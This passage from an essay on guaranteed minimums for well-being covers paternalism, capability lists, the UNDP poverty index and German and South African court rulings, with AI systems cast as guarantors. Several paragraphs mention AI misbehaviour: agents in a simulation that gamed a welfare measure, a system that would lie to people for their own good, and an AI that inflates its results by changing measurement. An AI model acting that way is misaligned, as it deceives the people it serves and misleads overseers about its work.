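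Kandasamy ran simulations in which AI agents learned to raise the measure by trial and error. The agents found a solution with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which satisfied the measure but defeated its purpose. He concludes that redistribution needs its own floor, enforced separately. This is one simulation built on one researcher's equations, so it is weak evidence about real economies, but it is a good example of why thresholds should stay outside the quantity that a system maximizes.

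In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing optimizing altogether with satisficing, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pursuing any single objective to the extreme. They use Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring marks the least that people need and whose outer ring marks the most that the planet can bear. In one hypothetical scenario, AI improves health and education but worsens employment and social cohesion, and reduces nutrient pollution but uses more water. In their view, the improvements do not make up for the shortfalls.

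The outer ring helps because a guarantor that must stay within limits on energy and materials cannot keep building spare hospitals to gain a little more certainty. But the limits are on environmental damage, and a system could take control of Tove's town without using much energy. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a catastrophe if an AI has the task of getting everyone into the Doughnut than if it has to maximize economic output. That seems right, but maximizing economic output is a very bad goal to compare against. Their ban on pursuing any objective to the extreme would also have to cover the pursuit of certainty. They also prefer AI tools that people use for particular problems to systems that act on their own. This would avoid most of the danger, but people and governments would have to provide the guarantee themselves.

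### Floors on what an AI system does

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend a minimum made up of standards for the AI system's conduct rather than a list of human goods. They want AI to be as competent as possible at solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Better results never justify crossing those limits. If the system can't find an acceptable way to help, it can refuse, which satisfies every limit at once.

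They explain why honesty has to be a limit with what they call the paternalism loophole. People often do better when they are a little deluded. A patient with too much faith in a treatment may be more likely to stick to it, and an overconfident runner may train harder for a marathon. A system that optimizes only for outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own good. If honesty were one more good to weigh, a large enough benefit would outweigh it.

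A floor of human goods has the same loophole. A guarantor could raise Tove's chances of staying healthy by using a false avalanche warning to keep her off the winter routes. A rule of honesty would prevent this. But Kazeev and Phan's floor would do nothing for someone with no food, since a system can be accurate, honest and lawful while declining to help. The two kinds of floor work best together, with one setting out what people must have and the other limiting how the system may provide it. Even the limits on conduct are a little flexible in practice. Kazeev and Phan would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch, because customers would abandon one that refused, but they would not let it invent a testimonial.

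AI developers already publish some rules of this kind. The constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict what it does, but not turn it against the people who use it. Whatever the business says, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, point them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks some of its rules above any instruction from a business. These protections are modest, since someone who learns that a chatbot cannot help her still has to find somebody who can. They are close in spirit to Condition 1 because they stop a system from closing off a person's other options but do not guarantee that she has any.

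### The complaint that a floor has no positive aim

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, think work on AI safety has concentrated too much on preventing harm, and they want AI systems that actively support human flourishing. They compare this work to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness but much less about living well. A system that only avoids bad outcomes ends up in a large "satisficing" region, where it is safe but doesn't aim at anything good.

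This complaint fairly describes a system that follows only Condition 1 or Kazeev and Phan's limits. It applies less to a guaranteed minimum, which gives a system a great deal to do until everyone has enough. It does apply above the thresholds, because the minimum doesn't specify what would be good for Tove once she has enough health and company.

London and Heidari answer this by judging further help, once someone can live above all the thresholds, by how well it serves her own life plan rather than by the list. This resembles the change of reasons that Shields described, and it gives the system a positive aim without having it maximize any item on the list. Laukkonen and colleagues might well accept this approach. They also warn that a system with hidden ideas about the good life could become paternalistic, and they want people to decide for themselves which goals it should support, including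 long-term goals that conflict with what they want today. If Tove asks for help planning a winter climb, a system built this way should help her, even though the climb would not improve her health score.

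## Whether a guaranteed minimum avoids paternalism

Paternalism can enter a guaranteed minimum through the content of the list, through the form of provision (goods, or the means to buy them), and through enforcement, if people have to use what they receive. A guarantor that leaves Tove free to climb in winter has avoided paternalism in enforcement, the most obvious kind. But it has still decided that health and company are what she is entitled to, and it may have sent her a rescue beacon when she would rather have had the money. Nussbaum's best-known defence, that nobody has to use a capability, applies only to enforcement.

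### The content of the list

Ian Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, argues that capability theorists move between different accounts of freedom because they want to avoid both paternalism and fetishism, which here means caring about opportunities regardless of what they are good for. Avoiding paternalism leads them to emphasize capabilities, while avoiding fetishism leads them back to functionings. Carter distinguishes three ways of relating capabilities to functionings, each paternalist to some degree. Even on the least paternalist one, somebody has to list functionings before anyone can say which capabilities people should have. A woman who wants something not on the list can turn down everything on it, but she can't exchange it for what she wants.

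Carter thinks capability theorists can remove every trace of paternalism only by accepting that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that having an option is worth something whatever the option is. In practice, people would receive cash as far as possible instead of, for example, an operation that lets them walk.

It isn't obvious that a list of guaranteed goods is seriously paternalistic. An offer you can refuse does not interfere with you in the way Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires. A list may also exist for a reason that has nothing to do with the recipient's good. If a town pays for operations but not for violins, the townspeople may think they owe each other operations but not violins. This reason is weaker if an AI system could easily supply both to everyone, because refusing the violin would then look more like a judgement about what is worth having.

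Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell object to the content of Nussbaum's list by imagining a Humourless Warrior, who has no sense of humour and likes to use force. Under the list, he has to help pay for other people's play, which he considers worthless, while nobody has to help him fight. Claassen and Düwell would guarantee only the capabilities that people need to act at all, much as Doyal and Gough do. Jessica Begon, in *Capabilities for All?* (2017), thinks Nussbaum can answer them, because the Warrior can see that play matters to other people without wanting any himself, just as someone who never votes can see why others should be able to.

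Begon's own objection concerns people who cannot do what a capability is supposed to let them do. Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, but an asexual person has no sexual desire and may be incapable of it. Her description of affiliation includes being able to imagine another person's situation, which many autistic people find difficult, and many of them do not think their lives are worse as a result. If treatments existed, a guarantor could offer them and let people refuse. Begon objects only to justifying the offer by saying that nobody can live with dignity without these abilities, which is insulting even to someone free to refuse.

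She would guarantee control over important domains of life instead of opportunities for particular functionings. People would then be entitled to control their sexual lives, which a celibate monk, a free-love hippy and an asexual person could all value. This would also change what the guarantor has to provide. If the guarantee is an opportunity to hear, a deaf woman is entitled to a cochlear implant, which she may decline. If it is control over sensory experience, she can have the implant, but she can also ask for interpreters, visible traffic signals and an education in a language she can use.

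Nussbaum can reply that her list is for political purposes only and is open to revision, so anyone who finds an item insulting can argue for changing it. She also thinks people come to value the central capabilities through experience, as those who have learned to read usually do. That is a good reply about literacy, but an asexual person's lack of interest in sex is not due to lack of experience. Finally, Nussbaum could say that she meant control all along. Begon would accept this, provided that Nussbaum also gave up her policies of protecting people's functioning against their wishes.

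Begon's version is less paternalistic than Nussbaum's, and more useful to people with unusual lives. But she concedes that we can identify the important domains only by looking at the functionings people might pursue in them. She also has to assume that people should control their own lives, which a religious conservative may dispute in the case of sex. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a domain, such as health but not violins, so Carter's complaint still applies in a mild form.

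### Benefits that people reject

The content of the list matters more if its goods do nothing for people who don't want them. According to the endorsement constraint, a good benefits a person only if that person endorses it. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher (not the Dworkin who defined paternalism), argued that other people's love does not improve a misanthrope's life if he regards it as worthless. Will Kymlicka wrote that "no life goes better by being led from the outside" according to values the person does not hold. If they are right, forcing someone to reach a threshold is self-defeating.

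*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), a study of Arneson's theory of well-being, explains why he rejects the constraint. Arneson imagines Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks the achievement worthless because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. He finds it hard to believe that such a bad reason could cancel the poem's value in her life. In a second version, Samantha loves someone who loves her back, but she is a Stoic who thinks attachments make life worse. She is content, but for other reasons. Arneson thinks the love is still good for her. He agrees that she would be better off if she valued the poem, but concludes that a good can benefit people who neither want nor enjoy it.

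Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not voluntary enough, from hard paternalism, which overrides even fully voluntary ones. If people can be completely wrong about their own good, their refusal is no longer a decisive reason to leave them alone. Arneson accepts this and so defends hard paternalism in principle. His most difficult case for Feinberg is a young man who wants to end his life over a minor disappointment, although he knows he would soon get over it. Arneson thinks others should stop him. Most people would agree, though a follower of Feinberg could doubt whether anyone in that state is choosing voluntarily.

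He also argues from fairness. Some people are much worse than others at making decisions, partly because of their genes and upbringing, and they tend to have worse lives. Restrictions help these people most, while people who choose well could do without them. Opposition to paternalism therefore looks to him like "an ideology of the good choosers".

Arneson still thinks governments should hold back, for three reasons. Autonomy is one of the goods on his list, so interference reduces a good in the person's life. Laws are blunt and restrict good choosers along with bad ones. Publicly labelling people as bad choosers also makes them feel inferior. The last two reasons depend on how clumsy states are. An AI system that knew everyone well could restrict only the bad choosers without telling anybody who they were. The value of autonomy would then be the only reason left to hold back, and it would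 protect people no more securely than it protected Ruth from the maximizing system.

According to the 2026 study, Arneson can't consistently rely on autonomy either. He defines it as pursuing goals that one has adopted after reflection, so putting it on the list makes people's endorsement matter again. He could answer that endorsement counts only within that one item, whereas the constraint would let each person veto any item. The study calls this a merely formal difference. But someone who doesn't want a treatment has good reason to prefer a veto, because it can't be outweighed.

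The study proposes a compromise called conditional objectivism. A good on the list benefits you, whether or not you want it, unless you would rationally reject it after informed and undistorted reflection. Under this view, a woman who has thought carefully about family life and concluded that a nuclear family is not for her could resist a state that promotes nuclear families because it considers intimacy good for people.

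It is difficult to decide which refusals are rational. According to the study, this depends only on how someone reached the refusal, not on whether their reasons are correct. Yet the study dismisses the refusal of Samantha, a Stoic, on the grounds that her philosophy is mistaken, which seems to be a judgement about her reasons. A guarantor with this much discretion could find something wrong with most refusals.

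A guarantor can provide a floor of capabilities without settling this dispute. It can offer Samantha treatment or a chance to meet people, and accept her answer, whether or not she would need to endorse these things to benefit from them. The dispute matters only if the guarantor wants to insist that she accept. *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* gives a further reason against insisting, based on Serena Olsaretti's claim that people are unlikely to endorse well-being that others force on them. If well-being requires both a real good and endorsement of it, her claim normally gives us a reason to protect what Carter calls the freedom to dysfunction. Her claim has exceptions, since many drivers who first wore seat belts because of the law would now wear them anyway.

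### Goods or money

Even if everyone agrees that people should be well fed, a guarantor must still choose between giving them food and giving them money. Governments often choose food because they think people would spend cash on something else. In *Testing Paternalism*, Jesse Cunha (2014) examined this reasoning using a randomized controlled trial that compared a parcel of ten foods with cash in Mexico's food assistance programme.

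The effect of a food parcel depends on what the family would have bought anyway. In an invented example, a family spends 500 pesos a month on food, including 20 on beans, and receives a parcel worth 150 pesos. If the parcel contains only food the family would have bought, the family can spend 150 pesos less at the shop and use the money for shoes, so the parcel works like cash. Economists call such a transfer infra-marginal. But if the parcel includes 60 pesos' worth of beans that the family cannot sell, the family will probably eat more beans than it would have chosen to.

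Cunha found that the Mexican parcel contained less food overall than households would have bought anyway, so it did not distort how much people ate in total. This varied a lot by food, and the parcel influenced which foods people ate because it supplied more of some than households would have bought. The differences in nutrition were small, and the parcel had little advantage over money as a way of getting people to eat more.

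The trial is good evidence against assuming that poor people need food parcels because they would neglect to buy food. It provides little evidence about surgery or schooling, which people do not buy every week and may put off for years. It also compares groups, so it can miss a single family that would have gone hungry with cash. No trial can show whether steering people towards better food would be acceptable if it worked.

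Small programmes may also be a poor guide to a universal one. Hidrobo (2014) studied transfers in two urban areas of Ecuador and expected them to have little effect on prices, because only about 2 per cent of the population received them and they raised recipients' income by 10 per cent. A guarantor that gave cash to everyone could not count on stable prices unless it could also increase the supply of food.

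Hidrobo also describes an argument for provision in kind that is not paternalistic, based on what economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. If you know that I will help you whenever you are hungry, you can spend the food money I give you on something else and wait for me to help again. I might give you food instead to protect myself. A guarantor is especially exposed to this because it has promised never to leave anyone below the threshold. T. M. Scanlon describes a man who would rather have help building a temple than be decently fed. If such a man receives cash, he may spend it on the temple and go hungry, and the guarantor will still owe him food.

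A man might want to spend his aid on a temple instead of food. If food is scarce, fairness to other people gives the guarantor a good reason to give him meals instead of cash. If food is plentiful, the guarantor can give him the cash and feed him afterwards, so insisting on meals would be hard to explain except as a judgment about whether temples are worth the money.

Money is usually the less paternalistic choice where people can buy what they need. They can't buy clean air or a functioning hospital individually, so the guarantor has to provide those directly. In other cases it could let people choose the form of help, for instance by offering Ruth a studio extractor or the same amount towards a new studio. Begon (2015) argues in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that it is wrong to artificially limit people to one option in a domain. A guarantor that could easily offer several treatments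 but provided only its favourite would be doing that.

### People who do not use the minimum

Capability theorists say that promoting capabilities will be the rule and promoting functionings the exception. In "Capability Paternalism", Claassen questions whether the exceptions would stay rare. Nussbaum gave some cause for concern in 2000, when she wrote that health has value "independent of choice" and that a government may to some extent bypass people's choices to protect it. The answers in hard cases differ greatly depending on whether the minimum guarantees capabilities or functionings.

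| Person | Floor of capabilities | Floor of functionings |
|---|---|---|
| An ascetic who fasts | She must be able to eat, and may refuse | She has to eat enough to be well nourished |
| A man who overworks | He must be able to afford to stop, and may carry on | He has to rest and see other people |
| Someone who gives up an entitlement for good | She may leave it unused, but whether she may give it up permanently is disputed | Giving it up changes nothing, since she still has to function |
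| A man addicted to a drug | He must have treatment available, and may refuse if he is able to choose | He has to recover enough to be healthy |
| A child | Offers are not enough, because she will need skills that she cannot yet choose to acquire | She has to eat, go to school and see a doctor |

The middle column is less permissive than it looks once the guarantor considers the future. People who neglect their health for long enough also lose the capability to be healthy. If a guarantor could always interfere now to protect capabilities later, it would end up requiring most of the functionings in the right-hand column. For a related reason, Brune objects to Nussbaum's attempt to avoid paternalism by separating capabilities from functionings. How far a guarantor may go to protect future capabilities probably has to vary by case.

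A short fast by an adult ascetic is the easiest case, because it leaves the ascetic's opportunities unchanged. Begon points out that Nussbaum can also understand a celibate monk, who gives up one functioning on Nussbaum's list for another that he values more. Begon expects Nussbaum to be less tolerant of someone who starves herself to meet an ideal of beauty, because beauty is not on the list. But a guaranteed minimum of capabilities provides no reason to treat the two people differently just because one has a more respectable motive.

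The test is whether the person is still able to eat. Someone with a severe eating disorder may be unable to eat even with a meal in front of her, and she is then below the threshold. Weight alone would not distinguish her from an ascetic who chooses to fast, so a guarantor would have to talk to them both. If the ascetic understands that a longer fast could do permanent damage, protecting her future capability justifies warning her and keeping food nearby. It does not justify feeding her by force, which would take away her control over her own body now to preserve it for later.

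Ruth is closer to the second case. The guarantor first has to find out whether she could stop. If she would lose her home by working less, she does not have the capability for rest, and the guarantor should fix that before it considers paternalism. If she could stop but prefers to finish her figures, each extra day in the studio still does a little harm to her future health. Raising small children on very little sleep and playing professional rugby also do gradual harm, so a principle that allowed the guarantor to stop Ruth would let it manage nearly everyone. The guarantor can keep treatment available and let her decide when to use it.

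Overwork can also reduce other people's opportunities. *Policy Without Paternalism* (Begon 2013) discusses Robeyns's example of two spouses with small children. Each could take a demanding job, but only if the other does not. Begon thinks that someone whose opportunity depends on another person's choice in this way does not really have the capability. If a father's long hours keep the mother from working, a rule that limits his hours for her sake isn't paternalistic towards him. Similarly, a limit on everybody's hours may help people who would like to go home but fear losing a promotion to someone who stays.

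Giving up an entitlement permanently is different from not using it. A healthy woman of twenty-five might want to exchange all future medical treatment for enough money to open a boatyard. She is well informed and may never need the treatment. Nussbaum, who would not let anyone contract into slavery, thinks interference is often justified when adults want to give up a major capability permanently. A guarantor can protect the woman's future capability with little interference. It can refuse to buy the entitlement and keep offering treatment, which she may keep refusing. Similarly, a state that refuses to enforce a slavery contract still lets people work without pay, but ensures that they can leave.

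Refusing such a bargain still deprives the boatbuilder of something, and refusing it for her own good is mildly paternalistic. Another reason to refuse, the Samaritan's, is that other people will not want to leave her untreated if she becomes seriously ill at forty, whatever she signed. That reason has nothing to do with her own good, and it is probably enough to justify making the entitlement impossible to sell.

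Some adults want a surgeon to remove a healthy limb. The guarantor cannot prevent this by declining to recognize a contract, because none is involved, and nobody can undo the operation. Begon would allow it, and she faults Nussbaum's theory for not allowing it. She thinks control over your body includes control over whether it is what most people would call healthy. A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise, because it helps to show whether the wish will last and leaves the final decision with the patient. Someone who strongly believes in protecting future capabilities will think this is too little. But a person who has lost a limb can still have control over how she moves and lives, particularly if the guarantor provides what she then needs.

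Addiction gives the strongest reason for interfering with an adult, because it can damage the ability to choose. As Begon says, people who take drugs at the expense of their health would presumably like to have both the drugs and good health. Some people use drugs for years while holding down a job and seeing their friends, and the case for interfering with them is no stronger than it is with Ruth. Others want to stop every morning and can't. They lack a real opportunity to be healthy, so a leaflet about a clinic is not enough, and brief compulsory treatment might be justified if it gave them back the ability to decide. This would be soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense. The treatment has to stop once they can decide, even if they decide to use the drug again. It could be less paternalistic still if a man had asked during a clear week to be held to treatment during the next bad one.

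Protecting children's future capability justifies interfering now, which is why Nussbaum allows compulsory schooling. A girl of seven who refuses to learn to read is giving up options that she cannot yet understand. Brune describes the freedom to choose between ways of life as a second-order competence, which people have to acquire. But the argument supports only what the girl needs to reach the thresholds as an adult, so it doesn't justify filling her evenings with violin lessons to maximize her options. It also needs an age limit, because a guarantor that kept finding adults not quite ready to choose could use it to run their lives. Past that age, the guarantor should have to accept a person's refusals unless it can show that the person is unable to choose.

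### When little paternalism remains

A guarantor can keep the remaining paternalism small if people never lose one good by refusing another. If Ruth lost her income support by refusing treatment, she would be only formally free to refuse. People also have to be able to reverse a refusal, so that someone who turns down treatment at fifty can ask for it at fifty-one. Within each domain, people need several real options, including money wherever they could sensibly buy what they need.

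The guarantor should override an adult only when it has evidence that she is unable to choose, not merely that she has chosen badly. The interference should end when she regains that ability, and someone other than the guarantor should be able to stop it sooner. The guarantor must also act openly. If an AI adviser changed what Ruth wanted without telling her, her consent would mean very little.

Under these conditions, most of the remaining paternalism lies in choosing the list and refusing to let people sell their entitlements. Both limit what people can get from the guarantor much more than they limit how people live. But the conditions also mean that the guarantor will sometimes have to let a clear-headed adult seriously harm herself. An overstretched health service might never notice her, but a capable AI system probably would, and its designers would have to accept that it could only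 warn her and offer help.

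## Where the minimum is set and who sets it

A list of goods guarantees little until someone decides how much of each is enough. If the thresholds are very low, most people already meet them, and the guarantee protects them only from disaster. Meeting very high thresholds may take most of a society's resources and shape most of what people do, so the minimum starts to resemble the maximization target it should replace.

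*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey 2023) gives an example in which ten people share 30 units of resources and each is entitled to at least two. The floor takes 20 units and leaves ten to divide, so nobody can end up with more than 12. Hickey uses the example to argue that a floor implies a ceiling when resources are limited. We can extend the example by raising the floor. At 2.5 units each, only five units are left to divide, and at three units each, nothing is left and everyone has the same amount.

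A floor of opportunities avoids some of this, because Tove can ignore any opportunity, however generous, but she still has to follow the rules that other people's opportunities require. If everyone is entitled to the cleanest air engineers can provide, the guarantor may have to ban wood stoves and Tove's old van and move Ruth's studio out of town.

*Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen 2017) describes a version of the dilemma about urgency. If people have enough only when they are content, then a hungry man and a slightly dissatisfied lawyer both fall short, and the theory can't explain why hunger matters so much. If people have enough once their basic needs are met, then the gap between someone who can barely feed herself and a billionaire doesn't count. Nielsen grants that Shields's shift thesis solves this problem, since we can set a modest threshold and still object to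 inequalities above it.

Nielsen would rather keep a demanding threshold and stop there. He thinks people find this unattractive because of an illusion that numbers create. Suppose a score of 5 stands for a stable income, decent housing, good health, reliable medical care and good schools for one's children. It is hard to say what a life with a score of 1,000 could contain, because nobody can be 200 times as well housed and healthy as that. He is right about many goods, and a high threshold for those need not become an endless task. But his argument fails for at least one good, years of healthy life, because 160 years is twice as much as 80.

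### Whether every exact line is arbitrary

Critics of thresholds often say that any exact line is arbitrary. Why should 2,000 calories a day be enough, and 1,999 too few? Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, replies first that we sometimes know where the line should go. If justice requires only that people be well nourished, the threshold is the amount of food that takes.

This leaves the minimum unsettled, because somebody still has to define "well nourished." Statisticians often treat adults as undernourished if their body mass index (weight relative to height) is below 18.5, but a woman at 18.4 is in practically the same condition as a woman at 18.6.

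Timmer's second, better reply is that we can often tell which side of a line people are on without knowing exactly where it is. After the tsunami of 26 December 2004, huge numbers of people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand had too little food, shelter and medical care by any reasonable standard, and nobody needed a precise threshold to see it. Timmer adds that drawing a threshold just means dividing a scale into ranges, so a good reason to distinguish deprivation from sufficiency is a good reason to have a threshold. The difference between the ranges can be real even if the border is vague, as it is between childhood and adulthood.

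A guarantor still has to decide how to treat people near the border. Timmer suggests treating them all as below it, putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that they are above it, or leaving the decision to officials. If the floor is one of opportunities, the first option seems best, because someone who is mistakenly offered help can turn it down.

A guarantee can also use more than one threshold. Robert Huseby, as Hickey explains, separates the level that it is especially important for people to reach from a second, possibly much higher level above which justice no longer applies. A guarantor could treat a shortfall below the first as an emergency and a shortfall below the second as an ordinary task. Each line then matters less, because crossing it no longer takes a person from top priority to none. But there are also two lines that critics can call arbitrary. Hickey answers that a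 threshold can be legally or politically defensible even if it is, in some sense, metaphysically arbitrary. That seems enough for a public guarantee, as long as someone defends the line and others can challenge it.

### The one-third rule

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index shows how experts set a minimum. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes it with a research centre at the University of Oxford, using a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised. The method uses one kind of cutoff to determine when a household falls short on a single indicator and another to determine how many shortfalls make its members poor.

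UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) sets out ten indicators and applies them to four imaginary households. The last column of this table covers one of these households, which has five people.

| Indicator | The household falls short if | Weight | Household of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Any member measured is undernourished | 1/6 | Falls short |
| Child mortality | A child has died in the past five years | 1/6 | |
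| Years of schooling | No member who is old enough has completed six years | 1/6 | |
| School attendance | A child of school age is not attending | 1/6 | |
| Electricity | It has none | 1/18 | Falls short |
| Sanitation | It has no adequate toilet of its own | 1/18 | Falls short |
| Drinking water | Safe water is lacking or at least 30 minutes away and back | 1/18 | Falls short |
| Housing | The floor, walls or roof are of inadequate materials | 1/18 | |
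| Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 | Falls short |
| Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one item such as a radio or bicycle | 1/18 | |

One sixth plus four eighteenths is 7/18, or 38.9 per cent. UNDP counts everyone in a household that scores one third or more as poor, so these five people are poor. In another of the four households, a child has died and the family cooks with wood or a similar fuel. That household scores 22.2 per cent, so its members are not counted as poor, though UNDP calls people in households that score between one fifth and one third "vulnerable".

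Health, education and standard of living each have a third of the total weight, as in the Human Development Index. This weighting is simple, but it has some strange results. A child's death counts as much as having no electricity, no toilet and no safe water combined. If the household of five acquired electricity and a well, its score would drop to 27.8 per cent and its members would no longer count as poor, even though one of them was still undernourished. Nussbaum does not let a gain in one good make up for a shortfall in another, so she would have to count a household as poor if it fell short on anything.

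Measuring households also hides differences within them. If a son has completed six years of school, the whole family counts as meeting the minimum for years of schooling, even if his mother and older sisters never went. The housing indicator is based on materials, so a dry and comfortable house with a thatched roof falls short. Doyal and Gough would say that UNDP has confused a need for shelter with one way of meeting it. These are reasonable compromises for a survey that covers over a hundred countries, but they would be bad rules for deciding whom to help.

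UNDP calculates the index by multiplying the share of people who are poor by the average score among them. In the example with four households, 80 per cent of people are poor and their average score is 56.3 per cent, so the index is 0.45. This partly deals with the problem of Ada and Ben, because a government gets some credit for helping people who will still be poor afterwards.

According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent, are poor by this standard. More than half of them are children. The number has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010, by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis. A news report, allAfrica's *Kenya*, attributes 15.8 million of the increase to new population estimates for 95 countries that had no new surveys, so not all of the increase means that lives got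 worse.

The cutoff affects the totals much more than any such revision does. UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) gives enough detail to compare three cutoffs for the previous year's edition.

| A household is poor if it scores at least | Share of people who are poor | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 33.3% | 2.1 billion |
| One third | 18.3% | 1.15 billion |
| One half | 8.0% | 0.5 billion |

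The world has half a billion poor people or two billion, depending on where the poverty cutoff is set, and surveys can't determine that cutoff. Khaama Press' *UN Report Finds 1.2 Billion People in Poverty* puts the number of people with deprivation scores between one fifth and one third at nearly 952 million in the UN report's 2026 edition.

Comparisons between countries are steadier. Alkire et al. (2022) tested other plausible cutoffs and weights on 105 countries and found that the order of the countries mostly stayed the same, but some countries do switch places. In the 2025 edition, Pakistan's poverty rate is nearly three times Kenya's if the cutoff is one half (21.5 per cent against 7.5), while Kenya's is slightly higher if the cutoff is one fifth (51.8 per cent against 51.2).

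Who chooses the standard matters even more. In the same edition, 6.3 per cent of South Africans are poor according to the index, but 55.5 per cent are below the poverty line that South Africa's own authorities use. In Ethiopia, by contrast, 68.7 per cent are poor according to the index and 23.5 per cent are below the national line. The national lines measure money and the index doesn't, so they can both be right. But anyone who wants each nation to set its own thresholds, as Nussbaum does, should expect differences of this size.

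Experts made nearly all the choices behind the index. Survey respondents reported what they had but were not asked which shortfalls matter most. This is tolerable because the index only measures poverty, and no family loses a benefit when its score drops below one third. When a line determines what people receive, they have a much stronger claim to a say in where it is set.

### Germany: a right without a number

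In February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the basic benefit for people without work or other means. It held that everyone has a right to a minimum consistent with human dignity. It derived this right from the constitution's protection of dignity and its commitment to a social state. The minimum includes food, clothing, housing, heating and health, and some ability to keep up relationships and take part in social, cultural and political life.

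The judges left the amount to parliament and said they would intervene only if it was evidently too low or if parliament had not calculated it properly. A single adult received 345 euros a month when the benefit began in 2005, and the court did not find this evidently too low. It still struck down the rules because parliament had not calculated the amount properly.

Officials had started from what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, leaving out those already on social assistance. They deducted amounts for luxuries such as furs and gliders without checking whether poor households had bought any, and they left out education altogether. Children under 14 got 60 per cent of the adult rate, although nobody had studied what children need. The court remarked that children are not small adults, and gave parliament until the end of the year to redo the calculation.

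Parliament did so, and the adult rate rose by five euros. It had also changed the method, using the poorest 15 per cent of single people instead of the poorest 20 and leaving out alcohol and tobacco. The ruling seems to have done little to raise the rate, but officials now had to publish their reasons, so critics could argue about each deduction instead of just saying that the total was too small. Children also gained a separate package for things like school supplies and club fees.

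The court returned to the minimum in November 2019, in a case about a man who had turned down a warehouse job and then failed to take up a work trial. The job centre cut his benefit by 30 per cent, and later by 60 per cent. Under the law, a third breach within a year would have cost him the whole benefit. The judges held that the state may require people to help themselves out of need, and may cut the benefit by 30 per cent if they refuse without good reason. But it must make exceptions for hardship and restore the money once the person cooperates. The judges rejected the larger cuts, partly because the government had little evidence that these got people into work, but made an exception for someone who deliberately refuses a suitable job that is actually available and would pay enough to live on.

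Seventy per cent of a minimum seems too little. The court reasoned, roughly, that someone who could support himself by reasonable effort has a weaker claim to support from others. That makes some sense while others have to work to pay for it. The ruling in effect creates two thresholds, the full benefit and a lower one that the state can almost never go below. The arrangement also fails one of the conditions for limiting paternalism, because people lose one good by refusing another. The judges would presumably not call this paternalism, since the aim is to spare taxpayers. An AI system that could supply the benefit at almost no cost to anyone could not give that reason for reducing it.

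### South Africa: a right without a minimum

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and to sufficient food and water. The state must take reasonable steps, within its available resources, to achieve these rights progressively. In *Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court had to decide what this meant for Irene Grootboom and several hundred other people, many of them children. They had moved from a flooded squatter settlement onto private land, where officials evicted them and destroyed their shacks, and were living under plastic sheets on a sports field.

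A United Nations committee had said that each such right has a "minimum core" that states must provide before anything else. Human rights groups asked the court to define one for housing. The judges declined because they did not have enough information and people's needs were too varied. Some families needed land, some needed a house as well, and others needed only a loan. The judges instead asked whether the government's housing programme was reasonable. They found that it was not, because it was building houses for the future but had nothing for people who had no shelter at the time.

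This is a sensible way to identify a government that has neglected its most desperate citizens. Its weakness is that it gives nobody a claim to anything specific. The ruling did not entitle Grootboom to a house, and she still didn't have one when she died in 2008.

*Mazibuko* (2009) was a much better case for setting a numerical minimum, because people's need for water varies less than their need for housing. Johannesburg gave each household 6,000 litres a month free, and in the township of Phiri it had installed meters that shut off the supply after that until someone paid for more. The free allowance came to about 25 litres per person per day in a household of eight, but only 12.5 where sixteen people shared a connection. Five residents argued that this was too little. The High Court ordered 50 litres per person per day, and the Supreme Court of Appeal reduced this to 42. The Constitutional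 Court set no amount and upheld the city's policy as reasonable.

The judges thought that what counts as enough water depends on circumstances and changes over time, so a fixed amount might do harm. They also thought that a government is better placed than a court to investigate such questions, and that voters can hold it to account for its answers. Both are fair points, but they are better reasons for letting the city revise the number than for having no number. The judges could have started from 42 litres and let the city explain why less was enough. Instead, the residents had to show that the policy was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that they were short of water.

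The case still achieved something for them. The city changed its policy several times during the case, and the court gave the litigation some of the credit. A year earlier, in a case about more than 400 people whom Johannesburg wanted to remove from unsafe buildings, the same court had ordered the city to negotiate with them before the court would decide anything. The two sides agreed on repairs and somewhere else to live. Such negotiation probably gives the people affected more influence than any of the other procedures here, though it works best with a few hundred people and a definite problem.

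The German court has the more useful approach for a guaranteed minimum. It let parliament choose the number but required it to state one and to give reasons that outsiders could check. Elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much taxpayers should give up, but they also have a motive to set the minimum low, so someone else should examine their reasoning. Judges are well suited to do this, though much less suited to set the amount themselves, such as how many litres of water a family needs.

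### When far more becomes possible

Abundance would weaken several of these arguments for caution. The judges in *Grootboom* lacked information about people's needs, but a capable AI system could find out what each household was short of. German politicians and Johannesburg both had budgets to protect, a concern that abundance would ease. In Hickey's example, if the ten people had 300 units instead of 30, guaranteeing each person three would take only a tenth of the total.

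People would still disagree about how much is enough. An AI system could tell them what each level would cost and what it would do for them, probably better than any ministry could. But that would not make it the right judge of where to set the minimum, just as the statisticians behind the index cannot prove that the line belongs at one third. An AI system responsible for guaranteeing the minimum also should not be the only judge of whether it has done so, since it could improve its reported results by changing how they are measured.

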